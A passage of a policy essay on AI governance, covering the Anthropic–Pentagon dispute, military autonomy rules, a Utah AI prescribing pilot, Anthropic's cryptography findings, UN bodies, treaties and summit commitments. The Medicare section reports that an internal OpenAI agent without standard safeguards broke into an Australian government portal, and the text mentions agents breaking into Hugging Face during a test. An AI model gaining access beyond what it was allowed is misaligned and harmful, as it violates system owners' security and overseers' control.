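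For now, Anthropic cannot sell to the Pentagon, and contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors may use it elsewhere, and other agencies may still buy it. MeriTalk described this division after the April ruling, and later decisions appear to have left it in place. Winning the rehearing might not restore the contract. When Lin (2026) blocked the government's measures in March, she specified that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products. Michael has since ruled out the company's return, according to Stan (2026) in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. As the title suggests, he also sees export controls as a way to restrain developers, so a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms may risk export restrictions as well as a lost sale.

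### Who should set the limits on military use

The government's best argument is accountability. Voters elect the president, and Congress can investigate the Pentagon, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A practical argument is that a commander who relies on a model needs to know it will not refuse halfway through a mission. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says the court ignored the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Government lawyers added that AI models are too vast and opaque for the department to inspect as it would hardware.

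Anthropic's Amodei argued in February that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also said the law has not caught up with AI surveillance, because agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. If he is right, allowing "all lawful uses" would permit much of what the department says it doesn't want. Anthropic also warns in its petition for a rehearing that the decision leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

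The accountability argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. The worry about a refusal during a mission also has milder remedies. A contract could list the forbidden uses, require long notice before the supplier changed them, and let the department keep a tested copy of the model on its own machines.

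OpenAI took a middle course. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but said that its contract referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and weapons and that it would keep running its own safeguards. Those safeguards give OpenAI some technical control but no formal veto. The contractual protection is only as strong as the laws and policies it refers to, some of which the Pentagon writes.

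The public learned how the negotiations had gone mostly because Anthropic sued and the court released the emails. Without the lawsuit, Anthropic and the department would have decided what anyone else heard about the limits on military AI.

### Rules on human control of weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define what level is appropriate, and it does not require a person to approve each strike. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself generally needs approval from senior officials before the military develops it and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews in cases of urgent military need.

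Under these rules, a fully autonomous weapon can be lawful, although Anthropic's terms prohibit building one with Claude. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Parnell's assurance about human involvement therefore describes only current intentions, which a later official could change.

Congress has been firmer about nuclear weapons. The defense law it passed in December 2024 states as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain's defense ministry has said since 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording on such weapons. No treaty sets a firmer rule, although states have discussed autonomous weapons for years.

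American commanders already use AI in combat. During the conflict with Iran, the US military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans make the final decisions. How much this human control protects anyone depends on details that outsiders rarely see. An officer who has an hour to check one proposed target can find a mistake, but may simply agree with the software if there are a hundred targets to approve in that time. The military is the first to know when such a check fails, and it decides what to disclose.

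### Prescriptions by stages in Utah

AI is easier to regulate in medicine, because regulators can limit a system to one task and count its mistakes. Since 2024, Utah has been able to temporarily relax some of its rules for a company that agrees to conditions. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

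Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The 3/*n* rule gives a rough upper limit on the rate of serious errors at each stage. If physicians found none among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit would fall to 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, where the likely harm is irritated skin. For a blood thinner, the same rate could mean several deaths in a busy practice, so the state would want many more reviewed cases before it reduced its oversight.

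These stages are defined by numbers of patients, so oversight loosens in response to evidence only if the state also pauses the pilot when reviewers find too many errors. The evidence also applies only to the version of the model that produced it. If Nolla replaced the model after the 500th patient, a weekly sample might take months to reveal a new kind of mistake. The state would still not be the first to know, because the company and its reviewing physicians see each decision before any official does.

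Regulators can't copy this approach directly for a frontier model, which has no fixed list of tasks and could do serious harm the first time it fails. But hospitals, power companies and armies could use something like it for particular jobs, starting where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

### A discovery about encryption

Companies sometimes learn things that affect national security before any government does. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. Governments are moving their systems to these methods because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. One paper describes a new attack on certain lattice problems, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's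 *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

Outside cryptographers assessed the results quickly. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American standards of this kind. The group expects the attack to improve, but still advises organizations to keep moving to the newer methods. The assessment dates from November, so the group must have finished it by the day Anthropic published, and its members had presumably seen the papers earlier. On December 3, the US standards agency, NIST, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

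The proofs were in a form that a computer can check, so reviewers could spend less time checking the mathematics and more time assessing what it meant for real systems. A state without its own cryptographers would have had to rely on someone else for that assessment.

Anthropic knew about the attack first, and nothing in the public record suggests that a government could have decided when the company published it. NIST decides which encryption standards the US government uses, but it can't make a company warn it in advance. Anthropic's approach seems to have worked well, since the expert assessment came out with the news or very soon after. A less careful developer could have published the attack without an assessment, leaving banks and ministries to guess whether their systems were safe.

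In the same week, officials urged organizations to switch to the newer encryption faster because of discoveries about cryptography now in use, but withheld the details. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries had nothing to do with Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The secrecy protects people who have not switched yet, but it also means that a hospital deciding whether to spend money on the change this year has to trust the officials' judgment of how urgent it is.

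### The intrusion into Medicare

Australia had no warning when an AI agent broke into a government system in June 2026. In November, a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how slowly the news traveled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence in eastern Australian time.

Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.

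OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the flaw at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, but used an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, during a routine check of the inbox. They began to verify the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email.

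| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | OpenAI and, from September 11, staff at Services Australia |
| September 19 to 24 | 5 days | Also the prime minister's office and security officials |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public in a speech at the United Nations, 97 days after it happened. He said investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems might also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay, which he called "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too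 long'*, 2026).

His complaint is fair, though the government also lost some time. OpenAI waited at least four weeks after documenting the intrusion before reporting it. During that time, Services Australia could not fix the flaw because it did not know about it, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the company knew it had broken into a foreign government's system and could also have telephoned.

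OpenAI also had some control over when the public found out about the breach. Australian government staff worried that the company would announce it before they were ready, and they had no obvious way to prevent that, though Albanese ended up speaking first.

Data breach laws fit this kind of case poorly because they generally require the organization that holds the data to report, and here that organization hadn't noticed the intrusion. Australia's government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If such a law had already given developers 72 hours to report an intrusion by their own agents, as New York will for the incidents its law covers, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet discovered what its agent had done. To shorten that period, a law would have to require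 developers to monitor their agents while they run.

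## What the United Nations and treaty bodies have done

Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare intrusion in a speech at the United Nations, but no UN body could have made OpenAI report it sooner. International bodies can gather evidence about AI, host discussions and draft rules. A developer has to obey those rules only if a government with authority over it writes them into law.

| Body or text | Members | How it decides | Funding | Main result | Known effect on developers |
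|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Broad agreement among members | Existing UN resources and donations | Preliminary report, July 2026 | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and other groups | Makes no decisions | Existing UN resources and donations | Summary of its first meeting | None |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto by a permanent member | UN regular budget | Meetings on AI | Executives came to brief it |
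| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Each state chooses whether to join | Council members' dues | A treaty, not in force at the end of 2025 | None |
| UNESCO recommendation | 193 states when adopted | Vote of member states | Members' dues and donations | Ethical guidance and national assessments | A few companies pledged to follow it |
| OECD principles | 38 members and other states that sign up | Consensus | Members' dues | Principles and a definition of AI | Some developers publish answers about their safety work |
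| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 states | Consensus | Dues from those states | Mandate to draft a text by 2028 | None |

### How the UN's two AI bodies began

In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI with 39 experts from governments, universities and companies. James Manyika, one of its two chairs, was a senior Google executive. The experts could only make recommendations. In their final report, in September 2024, they asked for a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). They also discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one.

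Later that month the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which states promised to set up both bodies. States needed another eleven months to agree on the details. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets out those details and passed without a vote on August 26, 2025.

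The resolution keeps both bodies out of military matters. In *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (September 2025), Chatham House asked what this would mean for technology with both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its network or an army break into one.

The two bodies also have little money of their own. The resolution directs the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and invites donations, including from companies, as long as the amounts are made public. In its report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and acknowledges that it could not have done its work without its donors. None of the donors it names is an AI developer, though Chatham House reported that some experts worried about corporate funding.

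### Forty experts who cannot inspect a model

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members.

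The United States opposed the panel's first list of members in February 2026, but the Assembly decides by majority and approved it by 117 votes to 2. The panel has two American and two Chinese members. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

The panel summarizes existing research in an annual report and can publish shorter briefs in between. It does not test models, may not prescribe policy, and has no right to demand a developer's records. Developers voluntarily give the UK AI Security Institute access to some unreleased models, so it can learn things about them that the panel can't.

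The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, over one three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones. The text reflects broad agreement, but no member has to endorse every point, so a single dissenter could not block publication.

### What the panel found

The panel's most widely reported finding was that AI computing power is concentrated in two countries. In 2025, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The Next Web summarized this more loosely as two countries holding roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems.

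The figures match those from Epoch AI's incomplete dataset of clusters, and they show where the machines are, not who owns them. Finding more clusters could change the exact 90% figure but is unlikely to change the conclusion that two countries dominate.

The panel also found that many decisions about training data, safeguards and model releases "sit inside private firms." Government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Without independent testing like that for medicines or aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill."

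Most governments are poorly placed to change this. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Even in rich countries, most governments have too few technical staff to keep up. More than 40 types of rules, codes and guidelines already exist, but hardly anyone measures whether they work.

Policymakers therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", in which they can act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late to help. The panel's own schedule presents the same difficulty. It published on July 1, 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later that month, and its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The shorter briefs could fill some of the gap.

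Some critics wanted the panel to be more direct about who causes the harms it describes. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) write that neither the report nor the Dialogue did much to identify the companies and governments responsible. The panel's rules bar it from prescribing policy but not from reporting who did what, so it could have named more of them. But it would have had to rely on public evidence, which is scarcest for decisions companies make in private.

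### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can take part, but nobody negotiates a binding text. The first meeting, on July 6 and 7, 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

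The main product of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance was a summary by its two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the chairs described four areas of "emerging convergence", including AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. The delegates did not negotiate the summary, so it records the chairs' understanding of the discussion and does not commit any government to anything.

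The meeting of the Dialogue, the UN's main discussion of how to govern AI developers, produced no common safety threshold, incident reporting system or promise from a developer. Military AI was outside its mandate, and Aneja and Gupta found that domestic surveillance was largely missing too. They also write that the United States, which has most of the leading developers, stayed outside the Dialogue or on its edges.

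Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, called for further measures after leading the safety discussions in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, they argue that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They want the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing standards and open a formal channel between the panel's scientists and the diplomats. They also propose a trust fund to help poorer countries attend.

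The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its chairs will then consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, and these understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Oweke expects the review between October 2027 and August 2028 (*The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*). States could use it to give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, start work on a treaty, or shut both bodies down.

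On that schedule, treaty negotiations could not start before late 2027 unless states acted sooner. States can propose a General Assembly resolution on AI at any time, as the United States and China each did in 2024.

### Executives at the Security Council

The Security Council has much stronger legal powers than the General Assembly because it can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. In 2004 it used this power to require states to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It has not adopted anything similar on AI. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council could not impose a rule on developers that the American or Chinese government opposed.

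On September 23, 2026, Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, spoke at a high-level council meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their proposals but no decision by the council. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify them. Delangue wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and warned against leaving powerful AI to a few companies and countries.

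All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had suggested days earlier that the UN concentrate on detecting and sharing incidents, because they cross borders. She was speaking to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

In the Medicare case, a list of emergency contacts kept by the UN could have removed most of the nine-day delay between OpenAI's email and the news reaching the prime minister's office. It would not have shortened the weeks before that, when OpenAI knew of the intrusion and had not told Australia. Shortening that earlier delay would require a government to make reporting compulsory.

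### Guterres's one-year deadline

On November 23, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to take no more than a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

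The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must be held accountable. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

A Secretary-General can propose a framework but can't adopt one, and Guterres leaves office on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue it. The deadline is in November 2027, only about a month after the earliest likely date for the compact's review. States would have to begin serious talks well before that review to meet the deadline.

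Oweke helped establish both UN bodies while advising Kenya's UN mission, but he told Stokel-Walker in September that the developers' calls for a slowdown were unlikely to materially change anything at the UN in the short run. A larger UN role would require persuading the US government and its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task."

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first international treaty on AI intended to be legally binding. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature on September 5, 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. China has not signed.

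Signing the convention does not commit a state to carry it out. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. No signatory had ratified it a year after it opened for signature, so it was not in force at the end of 2025.

States that join the treaty must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, offer remedies to people whose rights AI systems violate, and consider whether to ban some uses. They report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which cannot fine states or companies.

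Its exemptions cover much of what frontier developers and their government customers do:

- **National security.** States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. National defense is outside the treaty altogether.
- **Research and development.** The convention doesn't cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
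- **Private companies.** States must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can choose to address the risks through "other appropriate measures".

If the United States ratified the convention, it could choose its own measures to meet its duties regarding private developers. Most training would fall under the research exemption. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so lawyers would first have to argue over whether that test could have interfered with anyone's rights. The convention could do more about a welfare office that uses AI to decide who gets benefits, because the office is a public authority using a finished product.

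### UNESCO's and the OECD's guidance

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of all 193 member states. Under the recommendation, which is not binding, AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and states should assess the ethical effects of AI systems. UNESCO helps governments find gaps in their laws and skills. In February 2024, eight companies, including Microsoft, pledged to apply the recommendation.

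The United States was not a member of UNESCO when it adopted the recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 and will leave again at the end of December 2026. The recommendation can still influence a ministry that is writing its first AI policy, but no frontier developer is publicly known to have held back a model because of it.

The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Several non-members, including Brazil, also support them. The principles call for AI that is transparent, secure and accountable and, like UNESCO's text, are voluntary.

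The OECD has had more influence through its definition of an AI system than through its principles, which companies can ignore. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both use very similar wording, and the definition in the AI Act helps decide whether that law applies to a company's product. Since 2025 the OECD has also collected developers' answers about how they manage risks under a voluntary code of conduct from the G7, a group of seven large democracies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part. Outsiders can compare the answers, though the companies decide how much to reveal.

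### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so the few powerful states that oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons can block them, even though most states want such rules.

In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva for a conference that takes place about every five years. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold favors a treaty, and his account shows how the proposal shrank over the week:

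| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
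| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly would not accept the word "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), an expert group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. Either country could still block a binding protocol at that point.

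The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about 77% of its members. A two-thirds rule would have required 86 votes, so the original proposal would probably have passed. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution about these weapons, but the resolution only arranged further consultations.

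Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. The expert group now has a deadline for producing a text. A majority of the group was willing to go much further, but gave up almost everything it wanted in order to keep two countries in the consensus.

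Supporters of the consensus rule can argue that a treaty does little good if the states with the most advanced weapons stay out. The same convention banned blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, before armies had used them widely. Supporters of a vote can cite the landmine treaty, which a group of states negotiated elsewhere after consensus prevented a full ban in 1996, and signed the next year. Most of the world joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

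Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention. A separate treaty could stop its members from buying fully autonomous weapons, but it would bind the Pentagon only if the United States joined. For American developers, the limits on such weapons remain those set by their own contracts, the law and the Pentagon's directive.

### Evidence and a seat for every country

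Chatham House predicted in 2025 that the UN's new AI bodies would be "mostly powerless" because of uncertain funding, rivalry between the United States and China, and the lack of any means of enforcement. The prediction has been right so far, at least on what developers do, since no company is publicly known to have delayed, changed or withdrawn a model because of the panel or the Dialogue. Nighat Dad, who served on the UN's advisory body, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their home governments control "the brakes".

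Chatham House thought the bodies could set agendas and create norms, and that imperfect cooperation was better than none. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, makes the stronger case for universal membership. He argues that many developing countries see the UN as a way to avoid depending on technology and rules they had no part in making. The OECD and the G7 can move faster, but most countries have no vote in either.

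Shared evidence also helps governments without a testing institute, which can consult the panel's report instead of relying on a company that wants to sell them a model. The UN's climate panel is an encouraging precedent. It published its first assessment in 1990, and states agreed on a climate treaty two years later. But global emissions kept rising for decades afterward, so agreeing on the evidence did not settle who would bear the cost of acting on it.

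The UN panel's evidence is also limited by what developers publish. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic can see far more of the company's work than the panel can. The resolution that created the panel cannot require developers to give it incident records and test results, and the panel would be much more useful if the United States or the EU required this.

Wider access to AI could also make poorer countries more dependent on the same few companies. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) warns that a proposed global AI fund could have this effect if those companies supply its models, chips and training. A country might build its own data center and still rely on Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's models.

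Aneja and Gupta suggest a more practical use for the Dialogue: helping governments write purchasing standards, disclosure rules and incident reporting systems that they can enforce at home. This would not require American participation or a treaty. One small country would have little influence by refusing to buy from a developer that does not report incidents, but a hundred governments with the same rule could cost that developer enough sales to make it reconsider.

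## Summits, coalitions and talks between the United States and China

Governments have also tried to agree on AI outside the UN, in groups of their own choosing. They have held four large summits since 2023 and formed two coalitions in the autumn of 2026, and Britain plans a third coalition. The United States and China have held direct talks. Almost everything these meetings produced is soft law.

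### Four summits

Britain hosted the first summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where its codebreakers had worked during the Second World War.

| Summit | Who signed | Which AI powers stayed out | Main promises | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None | Identify shared risks, support a scientific report, meet again | The report: full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026 |
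| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement); 16 companies, later 20 | China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement | Work on shared risk thresholds; companies to publish safety frameworks | Which companies published a framework, and whether thresholds followed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and blocs, including China and India | The United States and Britain | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI; a foundation for public-interest AI | Whether the foundation spends the $400 million its backers announced |
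| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organizations, including the United States, China and Britain | None | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI; companies to share data on how people use AI | Whether companies publish the data |

The number of signers grew as the promises became vaguer. The event's name changed from AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to AI Action Summit in Paris and AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as the agenda shifted from catastrophic risks toward investment and access.

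The Seoul ministers came closest to agreeing on a common limit on AI development. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported that they wanted the new government testing institutes to share data and make their testing guidelines compatible. The ministers listed factors that might affect how dangerous a model is, including its capabilities, safeguards and foreseeable misuse. They hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contains no thresholds.

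Britain said it refused to sign in Paris because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation. A year later, both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which asked so little that the United States could sign it while still opposing international rules. The leader of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

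The companies' promise in New Delhi was also easy for some of them. Anthropic, for example, had already spent a year publishing data on how people use Claude.

A smaller agreement at Bletchley, which China did not join, had more practical effect. Ten governments, the EU and several developers agreed that governments should be able to test models before release. Politico reported five months later that Google DeepMind was the only major lab to have given Britain's institute pre-release access. The agreement set no deadline or penalty, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since given the institute access too.

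### What became of the Seoul company commitments

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit are easier to check than most summit promises because they had a deadline and required a public document. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit opened on February 10, 2025.

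The framework had to explain at what point a risk would become intolerable, how the company would keep the risk below that point, and what it would do if it couldn't. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of published frameworks.

| When the company published | Signers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, OpenAI | 5 |
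| February 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) | 7 |
| Not on METR's list in December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | 8 |

Twelve of the 20 signers (60%) had published something at about the right time, and METR's count was still 12 ten months later. All three Chinese signers are in the last row, along with Mistral, the only signer from the European Union. The leading American developers all published at least a draft.

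Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the promise, and the frameworks were thin. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or named a capability that would make it pause development.

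Those scores depend on the graders' criteria, and AI developers have far less history than airlines do for estimating the chance of a disaster, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. But the Seoul text specifically called for thresholds, so companies that haven't set them have also failed by their own standard.

Critics have accused signers of two more specific breaches. xAI's draft covered only future models, and the company promised a final version within three months but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing safety documentation for it. That August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The agreement allows companies to withhold sensitive commercial information and sets no date for publishing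 test results, so Google could argue, somewhat awkwardly, that the delay complied with its wording.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising a pause is harder to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. The Seoul text requires Anthropic not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards can't keep a risk below the company's threshold. But Anthropic sets its own thresholds, so it can decide for itself whether that condition has been met.

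No signer has faced a formal penalty, and nonprofits such as METR track compliance because no government has that job. The commitments have still had a lasting effect through legislation, since California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice made it a duty for the largest developers to publish or document a framework. A large enough company that ignored its promise in 2025 may now be breaking California law.

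### The G7 code, the testing network and China's proposal

The G7's code of conduct is older than the Seoul commitments and covers more. It came out of the Hiroshima process, a series of talks Japan led in 2023, and lists eleven actions for developers. These include testing models throughout development and use, reporting incidents, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognize AI-generated content.

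The OECD's questionnaire about the code opened in February 2025. Twenty organizations answered in the first round, including several Japanese electronics and telecom companies that do not build frontier models. Meta and xAI did not. The OECD does not inspect companies to verify their answers. Governments still treat the process as a foundation, and the signers of November's Paris Call named it among the efforts they wanted to build on.

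The network of government testing institutes also grew out of the Seoul summit. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. The institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare results. An early exercise showed that small differences in setup could change a model's score. The comparisons are useful because governments can't share a safety threshold if they measure the same model differently.

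In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The network has no right to demand access to a model. It has no testers of its own, so it depends on its members, and the American member has stopped publishing reports. The network is still operating, and the Paris Call's signers want it to make test results easier to compare across countries.

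China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. The organization would be based in Shanghai and give particular attention to developing countries, which have little say in the G7 or the testing network. At the end of 2025 it was still a proposal, with no charter in force. The understandings that China published after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 do not include it.

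### Three coalitions in one autumn

The AI break-ins of summer 2026 led governments to try again.

| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 21, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | Planned for 2027 |
| Governments | 20 states and the European Commission | 9 states | None yet |
| Companies | None | 9 on the latest list, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | None yet |
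| Notable absences | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | United States, China, Germany, European Commission; Google, Meta, xAI | Depends on the G20 talks |
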